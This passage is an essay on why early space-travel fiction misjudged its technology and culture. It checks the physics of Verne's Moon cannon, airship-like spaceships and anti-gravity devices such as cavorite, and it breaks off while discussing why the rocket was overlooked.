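# Why Early Space-Travel Fiction Misjudged Its Technology and Culture, and What That Implies for Forecasting

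## Early space-travel stories and what counts as a prediction

Between the 1860s and the 1960s, novelists, magazine writers and film-makers described journeys to the Moon and planets that were not yet possible. Two images from these stories have outlasted most of the others. One is from Jules Verne's 1865 novel, in which a giant cannon in Florida fires a hollow shell carrying three men at the Moon. The other is of passengers cruising to Venus in a vessel much like an airship. It appears in George Griffith's 1901 novel, where the passengers are a honeymooning couple, and in German popular fiction before the First World War.

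Neither happened. Rockets made the journey, and uncrewed probes went first. The Soviet Luna 2 struck the Moon in 1959, and the American Mariner 2 flew past Venus in 1962. On 20 July 1969 Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in a craft that the United States government had ordered and paid for. No one has gone to Venus. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Prediction* credits the writers with expecting space flight at all, but calls their technical and social details "appallingly wrong".

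### The main works

Stories about voyages to the Moon are much older than Verne's. Lucian of Samosata wrote one in the second century, and most of those that followed were satires. Verne's stands out because he supplied calculations for the vehicle.

- 1865: In Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* an American gun club builds the cannon, and a sequel follows the three passengers around the Moon and home.
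- 1869: Edward Everett Hale's "The Brick Moon" puts an artificial satellite, built of brick, into orbit as an aid to navigation.
- 1880: Percy Greg's *Across the Zodiac* sends a traveller to Mars by an antigravity force, with a small garden on board.
- 1897: In Kurd Lasswitz's *Two Planets* the Martians arrive first, in craft that cancel gravity.
- 1901: Griffith's *A Honeymoon in Space* takes its newly married couple on a tour of the planets.
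- 1901: H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* lifts two Englishmen in a sphere coated with "cavorite", an invented substance that blocks gravity.
- 1902: Georges Méliès's film *A Trip to the Moon* brings back the cannon and loads it with astronomers.
- 1926: Hugo Gernsback launches *Amazing Stories* in New York, the first magazine to print nothing but science fiction.
- 1928: E. E. Smith's *The Skylark of Space* carries the adventure out among the stars.
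- 1929: Fritz Lang's film *Woman in the Moon* shows a rocket built in stages.
- 1936: The film *Things to Come*, from a script by Wells, ends with a Moon gun again, seventy-one years after Verne's.
- 1947: In Robert Heinlein's *Rocket Ship Galileo* a scientist and three teenage boys fly to the Moon.
- 1950: The film *Destination Moon*, loosely based on Heinlein's book, has private industry pay for the first landing.
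- 1951: Arthur C. Clarke's *Prelude to Space* describes the preparations for a first Moon flight from the Australian desert.
- 1956: The film *Forbidden Planet* sends a military crew to another star in a flying saucer.

### Depictions and forecasts

Speculative fiction covers stories whose world differs from ours because of an invention, discovery or event that has not happened. Science fiction is speculative fiction in which the difference has a scientific explanation. A depiction is what a story shows of a future, whether or not the author expects it to happen. A forecast is a claim about the future that its author means to be true and that events can prove right or wrong.

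The same gadget can appear as a forecast or as a depiction. In 1924 Archibald Low wrote that "in a few years time" people would chat to friends in the street with a pocket wireless set. He was contributing to "To-Day and To-Morrow", a series of more than a hundred short books about the future, which the literary scholar Max Saunders describes in Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*. Low's statement is a forecast, so readers can check it against what happened. The first call from a hand-held mobile phone came in 1973, so he was right about the device but badly wrong about the date. Everybody in Heinlein's novel *Space Cadet* (1948) also owns a pocket telephone, but this is a depiction because Heinlein wasn't claiming that such telephones would exist.

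Retrofuturism covers both past visions of the future as later people see them and later art that imitates those visions. The critic Harlock cites as an example the animated film *The Incredibles*, which is styled after the future that Americans of the 1960s expected, and adds that such art does not try to predict accurately. Retrofuturist art probably also makes past visions seem odder than they were to people who know them mainly through it, because artists revive the ones that look best, such as a brass-fitted Moon shell rather than a page of fuel calculations.

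### Can a story be wrong about the future?

A novelist who sends a couple to Venus does not assert that any couple will go, so on one view it is a category mistake to list the book's "errors". Ursula K. Le Guin took this view in her 1976 introduction to her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness*. She objects to the common definition of science fiction as extrapolation, the extension of a known trend beyond the range in which anyone has tried it. She compares a novelist who works that way to a scientist who feeds mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people. The result is nearly always cancer, she writes, and strictly extrapolative fiction likewise arrives at the end of human liberty or of life on Earth.

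Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, about people with no fixed sex, is a thought experiment rather than a prediction. Mary Shelley supposes that a young doctor makes a human being in his laboratory, Philip K. Dick supposes that the Allies lost the Second World War, and each works out what would follow. Physicists use thought experiments to describe the world as it is, and Le Guin holds that novelists do the same: "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She leaves prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists.

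The critic Darko Suvin (1977), in *Science Fiction and the Novum*, reached a similar conclusion from his definition of science fiction. He adapted the term "novum", Latin for "new thing", from the philosopher Ernst Bloch, and used it for an innovation so central that it changes the whole world of the tale and governs the plot. This rules out the gadgets in a James Bond story. The writer must also make the novelty credible by the kind of reasoning that science uses. A flying carpet fails this test because the folktale gives no reason why it should fly. The science need not be correct, however. In Suvin's scheme, only near-future or "hard" science fiction must keep to what was possible according to the knowledge of the author's day, while other science fiction needs only a premise that does not contradict itself. Since the invented world is an analogy for the author's own, its value lies in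 what it reveals about the author's present, and on this reading Orwell's *1984* is about 1948.

These are good arguments against treating Le Guin's novel as a failed forecast, but they apply less well to Verne. In *Estrangement and Cognition*, Suvin (1979) concedes that science fiction did engage in "technological prognostication" at various times, citing Verne, the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Soviet Union under Stalin. Those examples cover a large share of early space-travel fiction. He ranks Verne's Moon novel as a lower stage of the genre because it adds a single new technical variable, the Moon missile, to an otherwise familiar world. The ranking is open to dispute, but the description fits a great many of these stories and points to where they went wrong. Suvin argues that human relationships will not stay the same for a generation while one element advances, and he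 criticizes professional futurology as well as novels for assuming they will.

Le Guin's argument also leaves more room for studying foresight than she may have intended. If novelists can tell only what they have seen and heard, then the assumptions they carry unexamined into the year 2000 show what looked permanent to them. The science fiction writer Joanna Russ complained of stories in which the parents live inside a huge amoeba but the world in their heads is still that of a commuter town in Connecticut or New Jersey. *Tomorrows That Never Were*, a Dilettante Army essay on the genre's obsolete futures, quotes her as saying "that world is never questioned".

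### Those who did claim foresight

Some early space-travel writers said that they kept to what could be done. In a 1903 interview quoted in JulesVerne.ca's *Jules Verne Re-visited*, Verne contrasted his cannon with Wells's gravity-blocking metal. "I make use of physics. He invents," he told his visitor, and then said, "show me this metal." (He also misremembered the book, and thought that Wells's travellers went to Mars in an airship.) Wells made the same distinction. In a passage from his preface to *Seven Famous Novels*, reproduced by the publisher Baen, he credited Verne with "actual possibilities of invention and discovery" and admitted that his own tales "do not pretend to deal with possible things". When Wells wanted to forecast, he did so outside fiction. In 1902 he lectured on the future at the Royal Institution in London. By then, according to James Gunn's *The Man Who Invented Tomorrow*,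 he had already written his last true science fiction novel.

Claiming to respect physics is more modest than claiming to predict the future, and Verne recognized the difference. In the same interview, he said the idea that his inventions had become fact was flattering but untrue. When his wife brought up the submarines, he answered "Aucun rapport" (no connection).

Editors made far stronger claims for the fiction's power to predict. Gernsback's first editorial in *Amazing Stories*, reproduced in full in Boing Boing's *Hugo Gernsback's introduction to the first issue of Amazing Stories, 1926* (2016), defines "scientifiction" as romance mixed with "scientific fact and prophetic vision". In it he called Poe, Verne, Wells and Edward Bellamy "real prophets" and wrote that Verne had predicted the modern submarine "almost down to the last bolt". The submarine was a poor example because, as The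 Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out, working submarines had existed since at least the eighteenth century. In 1937 John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Stories*, told his readers that he and they belonged to "a select circle". Such claims persisted. Walter Cronkite introduced Clarke and Heinlein as authorities during the television coverage of the 1969 landing. Dilettante Army reports that when someone asked whether any detail had surprised them, they said no, but they were answering after the event, when it is easy to feel that one knew all along.

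Two months after the first editorial, Gernsback admitted in *The Lure of Scientifiction* that a writer often "does not take his prediction seriously". By 1932, in *Reasonableness in Science Fiction*, he was scolding contributors for "scientific magic" and urging them to stick to science as it was known or might reasonably develop. Few of the stories he published met this standard, according to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, and very few writers in the genre have ever claimed to predict. So the editor's slogan does not make every story in his magazine a forecast.

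### A rule for reading the stories

Each story has to be judged individually. It counts as evidence about foresight if its author presents a means of travel as workable or takes a social arrangement for granted. Satire does not count, and neither does a device included only to get the characters to the scene.

Verne's cannon counts as a prediction under this rule because he gave figures for it and defended it as physics. Cavorite does not count, because Wells disowned it and Suvin classes it as an introductory device in a much richer novel. Griffith's ship runs on an invented force, so it is worthless as evidence about propulsion, but his assumption that an English lord would own it does count. Hale's brick moon is harder to classify. Its accidental launch in the story, by giant flywheels and with people on board, is a joke, but Hale was serious about its purpose, which was to help sailors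 find their longitude.

Readers can misjudge from the text how serious an author was. In the 1932 editorial, Gernsback presented Campbell's story "Space Rays" as a burlesque of careless science fiction. The historian Gary Westfahl thinks that Campbell did not intend satire and that Gernsback was using him to lecture other writers. If the magazine's editor could misread a story, or pretend to, later readers should expect some doubtful cases. The rule should also apply to successes, so a writer who isn't blamed for a plot device gets no credit if something like it later becomes real.

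### Escape velocity and g

Whether a means of travel was workable is partly a matter of arithmetic, and two quantities go a long way. Throw a ball upwards and gravity slows it until it falls back. Throw it harder and it climbs higher. Because gravity weakens with distance from the Earth, there is a speed at which the pull never quite stops the ball, and that speed is the escape velocity. For an unpowered body leaving the Earth's surface, ignoring air, it is about 11.2 kilometres per second, or roughly 40,000 kilometres per hour. The figure comes from setting the body's energy of motion equal to the energy it needs to climb out of the Earth's gravity:

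$$v = \sqrt{2gR} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 6{,}370{,}000} \approx 11{,}200 \text{ metres per second}$$

Here *R* is the Earth's radius in metres and *g* is the acceleration of a falling body at the surface, 9.8 metres per second squared. The body's mass cancels out, so a pea and a ship need the same speed. Reaching the Moon takes only slightly less. A rocket doesn't need that speed at ground level, because its engine keeps pushing as it climbs. A shell gets no push after it leaves the gun, so it must have all its speed at the muzzle, plus extra to make up for what it loses to air resistance.

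Engineers also use g as a unit of acceleration. A vehicle that accelerates at 1 g gains 9.8 metres per second each second, or about 35 kilometres per hour. At 3 g, the seat presses on a passenger's back with three times the passenger's ordinary weight. A vehicle that starts from rest and accelerates steadily to a speed *v* over a distance *d* has an acceleration of *a* = *v*²/2*d*, so reaching the same speed in half the distance takes twice the acceleration. At 3 g, a vehicle needs a little over six minutes and some 2,100 kilometres to reach escape velocity. Verne's passengers had to reach a similar speed within the length of a gun barrel.

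## Verne's Moon cannon: a known machine pushed past its limit

In Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon*, a committee of four Gun Club members spends an evening deciding how long the cannon's barrel should be. They scale up from guns they already know and settle on 900 feet (274 metres). Verne was proud of how little he had made up. "There is no invention," he said of the cannon in a 1903 interview reproduced by JulesVerne.ca. He was right. Every part of the cannon existed in 1865 at a smaller size, which makes it an unusually pure case of extrapolation.

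### From Civil War guns to the Moon

Artillery was the obvious place to start because nothing else people had built could propel an object nearly as fast. Older, in *Jules Verne’s Empty Dream of Spaceflight*, points out that Verne's public thinks a 30-mile-an-hour train is fast and still finds a shot at the Moon "natural". The fastest shell the committee can name covers 800 yards a second, more than fifty times the speed of that train. Gunnery was also an old mathematical science, and Isaac Newton had imagined a mountaintop cannon firing a ball fast enough to circle the Earth. The American Civil War had just produced a generation of very large guns.

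Verne knew of an alternative, the rocket. Gizmodo's *How Jules Verne Invented Astronautics* notes that he put steering rockets on the shell and understood that they would work in a vacuum. According to the article, he chose a gun because readers would believe in it and because it let him satirize artillerymen who had run out of wars.

The Cambridge Observatory in Massachusetts tells the club that a shot needs a speed of 12,000 yards a second to reach the Moon. The club's president, Impey Barbicane, takes the record of 800 yards a second and says they must increase it twentyfold, though the correct factor is fifteen. To set the barrel's length, he starts with the gunners' rule that a barrel should be 20 to 25 times as long as the shot is wide. This gives 225 feet for a nine-foot shot. The club's secretary thinks that is no better than a pistol, so Barbicane quadruples it to 900 feet, without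 explaining why he chose four.

The members give even less reasoning for the amount of powder. One reports that the charge in the largest guns has fallen to a tenth of the shot's weight, which would mean about 2,000 pounds for the Moon shell. The others then call out 200,000, 500,000 and 800,000 pounds. Barbicane doubles the highest figure, then replaces the gunpowder with a quarter of its weight in guncotton, an explosive made by treating cotton with nitric acid. Invention & Technology's *A Manned Moon Shot* describes this as a guess.

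| Part | Verne's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle speed | 12,000 yards (10.97 km) a second | About 1 per cent too slow to reach the Moon, even without air |
| Barrel | 900 feet long, 9 feet across | 36 times as long as the longest gun the committee knows |
| Shell | Aluminium, walls 12 inches thick, 19,250 pounds | A hollow ball of that size would weigh about 34,000 pounds |
| Charge | 400,000 pounds of guncotton, filling 180 feet of the barrel | At the packing density in the English translation, it would fill about 340 feet |
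| Shock absorber | 3 feet of water under a wooden floor | Gives the passengers 3 more feet in which to gain speed |

The committee doesn't consider passengers, because the club at first plans to fire an empty shell and watch it through a telescope. After the workers have cast the gun, a Frenchman named Michel Ardan telegraphs that he will travel inside. The club changes the shape of the shell for him and adds padding, but it can no longer change the length of the barrel.

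### Twenty-eight thousand g

The shell rests on top of its charge, so it has 720 feet, or about 219.5 metres, in which to reach full speed. The formula for steady acceleration gives the load on anything inside:

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2L} = \frac{10{,}970^2}{2 \times 219.5} \approx 274{,}000 \text{ m/s}^2 \approx 28{,}000\,g$$

The push lasts 2*L*/*v*, or about 0.04 seconds. Invention & Technology gives the same 28,000 g, at which a passenger's body would weigh over 2,000 tons and be flattened against the floor. Billig's student poster, *From the Earth to the Moon*, gives 22,394 g, which matches the formula if the shell accelerates over the full 900 feet. If the guncotton really filled 340 feet, the load would be about 36,000 g.

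All of these figures are averages, so the peak must be at least as high. In a real gun the peak is much higher, because the gas pressure is greatest near the start and falls as the gas expands.

A person lying flat on their back can stand about 6 g, and 12 g can cause loss of consciousness. If the travellers could stand 10 g, the barrel would have to be about 610 kilometres long, some fifty times the depth of the deepest hole ever drilled. Even a mile-long barrel would subject them to nearly 4,000 g.

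The club could also have seen the problem in its existing guns, the longest of which was 25 feet long. A shell that reaches 800 yards a second in that distance undergoes about 3,600 g, so even the best artillery of 1865 would have killed a passenger. Barbicane's gun is longer, but its shell must travel 15 times as fast. Each pound of shell therefore needs 225 times the energy, since energy rises with the square of the speed, and has only about 29 times the distance in which to gain it. This makes the acceleration nearly eight times as great.

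Galileo published the law of steady acceleration in 1638, and any teacher of mechanics in Verne's day could have done this calculation. No one measured how much acceleration a human body can bear until the centrifuges and rocket sleds of the twentieth century, but the exact tolerance hardly matters when the overload is several thousandfold. Verne's prediction failed because he set aside a limit that was already in the textbooks, not because he lacked a fact.

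### Why the water could not help

Verne has a heckler at a public meeting object that the recoil will smash Ardan to pieces, and Ardan agrees that this is the one real difficulty. Barbicane then devises a remedy in which the travellers lie on a wooden disc floating on three feet of water, divided into layers by horizontal partitions. At launch, the disc breaks the partitions one after another and forces the water out through tubes.

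Cushions work by giving a body more distance in which to change speed. Someone who falls from a fifth floor onto a pavement stops within perhaps ten centimetres, so a metre of padding makes the stop about ten times gentler. Verne's travellers already accelerate over 219.5 metres. As the disc sinks, they lag behind the shell and keep gaining speed briefly after it stops accelerating. This adds only the 0.9 metres that the disc sinks, which lowers the load from 28,000 g to about 27,900 g. If the floor could sink through the whole twelve-foot height of the cabin, they would still feel about 27,500 g. David Darling also concludes that the shock absorbers would have done nothing to save the occupants.

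Verne seems to have mistaken the launch for a single blow. He writes of a "first shock" that the water will almost entirely destroy, as though the danger ended once the shell began to move. In fact, the floor keeps pressing on the passengers for the entire length of the barrel.

As a test, the club also fires a cat and a squirrel from a mortar in a padded shell, which climbs about a thousand feet and falls into the sea. The cat survives with slight bruises, having eaten the squirrel, and all hesitation disappears. To climb a thousand feet, a shell must leave the mortar at about 77 metres a second. If the mortar accelerated it over two metres, the cat felt roughly 150 g. The Moon shell has to go more than 140 times as fast, so the club is using a second extrapolation, from this test, to justify the first.

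### Iron, guncotton and air

The strength of cannon and the force of gunpowder both have limits, though Barbicane tells the club at the outset that they are "practically unlimited". Accelerating a shell of the stated weight at 28,000 g requires an average gas pressure of about 59,000 pounds per square inch, and Invention & Technology gives the tensile strength of cast iron as 20,000. Thicker walls would not help, because the stress on the inner surface of a plain tube is at least as great as the gas pressure, however thick the wall is. Two French engineers, Gabriel Lamé and Émile Clapeyron, had published the theory by 1833, although few gun-founders would have known it.

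Verne's charge holds enough energy to launch the shell, but not enough to move its own gas as well. A kilogram moving at 10.97 kilometres a second carries about 60 megajoules of energy, and a kilogram of guncotton releases about 4. Verne supplies about twenty kilograms of guncotton for each kilogram of shell, or 80 megajoules, which is presumably why Invention & Technology finds the club's guess reasonable. But the burnt guncotton weighs twenty times as much as the shell and has to follow it up the barrel. Moving that gas would take about five times the energy in the whole charge, even allowing for the slower gas near the breech. Adding more guncotton adds more gas to move, so guns that burn ordinary propellants rarely exceed two or three kilometres a second. This limit was harder to see in 1865, when physicists had only just begun to calculate how fast the molecules of a gas travel.

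Then there is the air. Barbicane reasons that the atmosphere is forty miles deep, that the shell will cross it in five seconds, and that so short a time makes resistance insignificant. But it is the great speed that makes the time short, and drag increases with the square of speed. A better way to judge the loss is to compare the shell with the air in its way. The column of air above a nine-foot muzzle weighs about 61 tonnes, nearly seven times as much as the shell at Verne's figure for its weight. The speed left at the top is roughly

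$$v_{\text{top}} = v_{\text{muzzle}} \times e^{-CM_{\text{air}}/2M_{\text{shell}}}$$

where *M* stands for mass and *C*, the drag coefficient, depends on shape. For a blunt cone *C* is about 0.5. Verne's shell would come out of the atmosphere with about a sixth of its speed, or a little over a third if it had the weight that its dimensions imply, and would fall back to Earth in either case.

On the way up, the air in front of the nose would become far hotter than aluminium's melting point of 660 °C. Invention & Technology says the projectile would have needed a heat shield, and that air resistance raises the necessary speed to 12.1 kilometres (7.5 miles) a second. Billig allows even less for air resistance and gives a total of 11.2 kilometres a second. Both figures look much too low for such a wide, light shell. However, Billig is right that people in the 1860s knew little about the layers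 of the atmosphere, so Verne has an excuse for misjudging drag.

Verne also corrected himself in the sequel. In mid-flight, the travellers calculate that air resistance has cut their speed by a third and that they should have left the gun at about 17,000 yards a second. They expect to fall back, but then discover that they are still climbing and conclude that the guncotton must have been stronger than anyone had calculated.

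### Did Verne know?

Several passages suggest that Verne knew the launch would kill the passengers. In the sequel, minutes before the firing, Barbicane says, correctly, that it makes little difference whether they are inside the shell or in front of it. Asked whether the water will protect them, he replies that he hopes so but isn't sure. One of the two dogs breaks its skull on the roof and dies, while the men suffer only a graze and some dizziness. Verne also gives the sound objections to Captain Nicholl, a maker of armour plate, who bets $4,000 that the cannon will burst and $5,000 that the shell will not go beyond six miles. On the physics, Nicholl should have won both bets, but in the story he loses them and pays in cash on board.

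Verne could also consult a mathematician, his cousin Henri Garcet, who taught at a Paris lycée and helped with the equations for the flight. It is uncertain how much Garcet helped, and Butcher (2025), in *Les Innovations dans Autour de la Lune*, says one can only speculate about his part in the sequel's technical ideas. But someone who could calculate a path to the Moon could certainly have worked out *v*²/2*L*.

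Other evidence suggests that Verne did not really understand acceleration. His travellers keep their weight for most of the voyage and float only near the point where the pulls of the Earth and Moon balance. In reality they would float once the shell left the atmosphere, because they and the shell would be in free fall together. David Darling considers this Verne's most significant scientific error. Both this error and the water cushion come from misjudging how hard the floor pushes on the passenger. Invention & Technology finds a similar weakness in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, where a submarine leaps out of the water without disturbing the captain's ornaments.

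Verne probably knew that the launch shock was the weak point, never calculated how severe it would be, and let his passengers survive because a sequel needs living characters. *Gordon Jones interview of JV* records him acknowledging a similar gap, a "technical hiatus" he had left on purpose in his account of the submarine's power supply. He didn't say the same of the cannon, for which he claimed without qualification to have used physics.

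By 1889 Verne was either more careful about the physics or more willing to joke about it. In *Sans dessus dessous*, the Gun Club tries to tilt the Earth's axis with the recoil of an even larger gun, and fails because the man doing its calculations dropped some zeros. According to Paris Observatory's *Jules Verne and Astronomy*, the first edition included a feasibility chapter by Albert Badoureau that was meant to forestall objections from experts but contains several errors.

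### Guns since Verne

Engineers have kept trying to build very long guns, and their results are a fair test of the idea's limits. Germany designed the V-3 during the Second World War to shell London from the French coast. Extra charges along the barrel fired in turn as the shell passed, to keep up the pressure behind it. Bombing stopped work at the main site in 1944, but shorter versions shelled Luxembourg that winter.

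The Canadian engineer Gerald Bull began Project HARP, the High Altitude Research Project, in 1961. Gizmodo's *Jules Verne Wants You to Shoot the Moon* says that he hoped eventually to reach orbit more cheaply than with rockets, and that the project ended before anything had got beyond the atmosphere. But in November 1966 a HARP gun in Arizona, made from naval gun barrels, sent a projectile to about 180 kilometres, well past the usual 100-kilometre boundary of space, before it fell straight back down. Bull later designed a far larger gun for Iraq, but he was murdered in 1990 before the work was finished.

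SHARP, a gun at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, addressed the problem of heavy gas by using hydrogen, which has the lightest molecules and therefore the fastest at a given temperature. An explosion of methane and air drove a one-ton piston down a side barrel full of hydrogen. The hot, compressed hydrogen then burst a partition and pushed the projectile along the main barrel at up to eight or nine times the speed of sound. Small laboratory guns of this kind have fired pellets weighing a gram or less at over seven kilometres a second.

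The Californian company SpinLaunch uses a long spinning arm instead of gas. The arm whirls the payload around inside a vacuum chamber and releases it. The load on the payload is *v*²/*r*, where *r* is the arm's length, which is the same load as in a barrel half as long. The company had made ten test launches in New Mexico by the autumn of 2022, none of which came close to space. To reach orbit, it plans to use a much larger arm and put a rocket inside the projectile.

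| Launcher | Length or radius | Speed (km/s) | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest, fastest gun known to the Gun Club | 7.6 m | 0.73 | 3,600 g |
| Verne's cannon | 219.5 m | 10.97 | 28,000 g |
| V-3, as planned | about 130 m | 1.5 | 900 g |
| HARP, 1966 | about 36 m | 2.1 | 6,000 g |
| SHARP | 47 m | 3 | 10,000 g |
| SpinLaunch, orbital plan | about 50 m | 2.2 | 10,000 g |

More than a century of work has thus raised the speed of large guns to about four times the figure Barbicane started with, but he wanted fifteen times. No gun or spinning arm has put anything into orbit. More speed alone wouldn't be enough, because an unpowered projectile fired from the ground either escapes Earth or follows a path that leads back into the ground. To stay in orbit, it needs a second push once it is up, so practical designs include a rocket.

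The designers have kept the gun but plan to launch only cargo. Water, food and rocket fuel can withstand 10,000 g in a strong enough tank, and so can electronics set in solid resin, as guided artillery shells show. A gun is attractive for cargo because most of the machinery stays on the ground and can fire again. Launching people safely would require a barrel too long to be practical, at least on Earth. On the Moon, which has no air and an escape velocity of only 2.4 kilometres a second, an electric launcher limited to 10 g would need a track about 29 kilometres long.

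## Airships and anti-gravity: why the rocket was passed over

Hans Dominik, a German electrical engineer who became a science journalist, dismissed Verne's cannon in one paragraph. In Dominik's *Die Reise zum Mars* ("The Journey to Mars", 1908), an Australian billionaire inspired by Verne fires a huge shell at Mars, and friction vaporises it before it leaves the atmosphere. Dominik's own travellers use anti-gravity, like most space travellers in the fiction of those years. Many of the others travel in vessels that look like airships. Hardly any use rockets, although the rocket was the only device of the period that could have worked.

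### Spaceships with propellers

The ship in Griffith's *A Honeymoon in Space* (1901), the *Astronef*, first appears over an Atlantic liner. It has a pointed metal hull 120 feet long, two propellers at the stern with a triangular fin behind them, and a helmsman at a small wheel under a glass roof. The liner's captain decides that it must be "an air-ship of some sort". He can see that it isn't a balloon, because it is coming against the wind, and it has no wings. What holds it up is an invented anti-gravity force. Its owner says he can do about 150 miles an hour through the air, or else "rise outside the earth's attraction", let the planet turn beneath him and come down where he likes. (He would still be moving east with the ground he had left, at over 1,000 kilometres an hour, so he would have to brake first.)

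Captain Mors is the masked hero of *Der Luftpirat und sein lenkbares Luftschiff* ("The Air Pirate and His Dirigible Airship"), a series of ten-pfennig booklets that began in 1908 and ran to 165 issues, according to *The best of the Encyclopedia of Pulp Heroes*. He uses an airship on Earth and a second vessel, the *Meteor*, in space. In *Cultivating the cosmos*, the historian Daniel Brandau (2012) describes drawings of the *Meteor* that show a metal Zeppelin on the outside and a comfortable study inside, with a bed, bearskin, books, globe and skull.

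The *Meteor* runs on a giant magnet. In Project Gutenberg's *Der Luftpirat und sein lenkbares Luftschiff 42*, the crew aim the magnet at the Earth to cancel the planet's pull, and the ship shoots upwards. They steer by turning the magnet, and they can slow to the speed of an express train and cruise back and forth in space like a ship at sea. In *Der Luftpirat und sein lenkbares Luftschiff 56*, Mors has already been to Venus and Mars. This time he points the magnet at Saturn to go faster, even though pointing it at the Earth is supposed to cancel the Earth's pull.

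Kurd Lasswitz had set the pattern in *Two Planets* (1897), where the Martians reach the North Pole in what Brandau calls giant dirigible spaceships. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, their hulls are made of "Stellite", a practically weightless substance. Lasswitz had taught Dominik at school in Gotha. In Dominik's story "Eine Erfindung" ("An Invention", 1902), a professor fits an anti-gravity motor to an airship, and the airship breaks loose with nobody aboard and floats into space.

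| Story | Craft | Drive | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasswitz, *Two Planets* (1897) | Dirigible-like Martian ships | Anti-gravity | Between Mars and the Earth |
| Griffith, *A Honeymoon in Space* (1901) | Metal airship with propellers | Anti-gravity force | The Moon, Mars, Venus, Ganymede, Saturn |
| Dominik, "Eine Erfindung" (1902) | Airship with a new motor | Anti-gravity | Drifts off empty |
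| Captain Mors booklets (from 1908) | Metal Zeppelin | Giant magnet | Venus and Mars, later Saturn |
| Dominik, *Die Reise zum Mars* (1908) | Steel sphere | Steel that lets gravity pass through it | Mars |

The popular picture of an airship cruising to Venus therefore fits Griffith and Captain Mors, but Mars was at least as common a destination. None of these ships relies on gas to lift it into space. Brandau does mention a 1912 parody in which the wind blows a married couple to Mars in an ordinary airship.

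The habit extended beyond Germany. John Jacob Astor IV, one of the richest men in America, published *A Journey in Other Worlds* in 1894. His travellers fly to Jupiter and Saturn using "apergy", a word that *Colonizing the Cosmos* (Morus, 2022) traces to Percy Greg's Mars novel of 1880. Astor is vague about how apergy works, but Morus takes him to mean some modification of electricity, which Astor's readers expected to power everything else in the future too.

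### Where an airship stops

An airship floats because it pushes aside a weight of air greater than its own. Each cubic metre of hydrogen lifts the difference between the two densities, which at sea level comes to

$$1.2 - 0.1 \approx 1.1 \text{ kilograms}$$

The Zeppelin LZ 4, which drew crowds in Germany in 1908, held about 15,000 cubic metres of hydrogen and could lift about 16 or 17 tonnes, including its own frame. Air thins quickly with height. Near 50 kilometres up, it has about a thousandth of its density at sea level, so a cubic metre of hydrogen lifts only about one gram. Full of gas at that height, LZ 4 would lift around 15 kilograms, but its frame and engines weighed many tonnes.

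Better materials help only a little. In 2013 Japan's space agency launched a balloon made of plastic film less than 0.003 millimetres thick, and it reached 53.7 kilometres, about one seven-thousandth of the way to the Moon. A vacuum has no air to displace, so a balloon there has no lift and its hydrogen only adds weight.

Propellers fail for the same reason, since they work by throwing air backwards. Suppose they did work, and the ship kept up 80 kilometres an hour, about what the best Zeppelins managed just before the First World War. Venus at its nearest is some 40 million kilometres away:

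$$\frac{40{,}000{,}000}{80} = 500{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 57 \text{ years}$$

The writers knew that a gasbag could not float to Venus. Brandau notes that the discovery of thin air at high altitude had long since ruled out the hot-air balloon as a spaceship. Griffith, Dominik and the anonymous writer of Captain Mors therefore gave their ships an anti-gravity device and kept only the airship's shape. Their difficulty was that they had no physics to explain how the device worked.

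### Cavorite and free energy

Wells gave the clearest account of how such a device might behave. In *The First Men in the Moon*, cavorite blocks gravity much as a sheet of metal blocks light. The inventor, Cavor, covers a glass-lined sphere with cavorite blinds. The sphere weighs nothing when all the blinds are shut, and when he opens those facing the Moon, the Moon's gravity pulls it in. Wells also considered side effects. The first sheet of cavorite makes the air above it weightless, and the surrounding air rushes in and shoots upwards, wrecking Cavor's house.

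If cavorite took no energy to put in place, it would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists had accepted by the 1850s. A sheet of it slid under a one-kilogram weight would make the weight rise. Once the sheet was removed, the weight could drive a machine as it fell, and repeating the cycle would run the machine forever without any source of energy. So if cavorite existed, putting it in place would have to use at least as much energy as it saved.

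Lifting one kilogram from the Earth's surface out of the planet's gravity takes about 62 megajoules. A sphere of three tonnes, passengers included, would need about 52,000 kilowatt-hours, and Cavor would have to supply all of it by pulling on the blinds. A strong labourer does perhaps half a kilowatt-hour of useful work in a day. At that rate, Cavor would need nearly three centuries.

This objection rules out a passive shield but not every anti-gravity ship in fiction. Griffith's travellers, for example, nearly run out of fuel on the way home, and a force that consumes fuel need not create energy. But nobody has found such a force, and Griffith gave no reason to expect one.

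Dominik's story shows the problem most clearly. His hero, Dr Müller, treats steel with one liquid to free it from gravity and with another to make it heavy again. Müller plans to let the ship fall towards the Moon until it is moving at about 200 kilometres a second, then switch its weight off and coast to Mars in a few hours. But a body that falls to the Moon from far away arrives at only about 2.4 kilometres a second. If it could then lose its weight before moving away from the Moon, it would keep that speed without using any energy, and could do the same at the next moon.

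Dominik saw, as Griffith did not, that taking away a ship's weight does not give it a push. Müller explains that a weightless object leaves the Earth because the ground curves away beneath it as the planet turns, while the object carries on in a straight line. He demonstrates with a visiting card that drifts slowly up from a desk. The slow rise is correct, because even at the equator, where Müller's ship starts, the Earth's rotation would raise the ship less than two metres in the first ten seconds. Yet in the story the ship vanishes from sight within seconds, and the guests at the farewell banquet are still eating dessert when they hear that it has passed the Moon.

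Verne's challenge to Wells, "show me this metal", was fair, but he could have made the stronger argument that cavorite conflicts with a law of physics. The gun he compared it with would have killed everyone inside the shell, whereas Wells's travellers leave the ground gently. Verne misremembered their sphere as an airship, which is understandable because fictional spaceships usually looked like airships by 1903.

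### A firework from the last century

Brandau finds that German scientists and technicians did not seriously consider the rocket as a means of transport until the 1920s. To most people in the late nineteenth century it was old technology. Armies had used William Congreve's war rockets in Napoleon's time, and modern artillery had long since outperformed them. By then, rockets were used only for fireworks, harpoons and coastal rescue. Brandau writes that they were too loud, clumsy and imprecise to belong to the future, "unlike the calm, weightless and floating airship".

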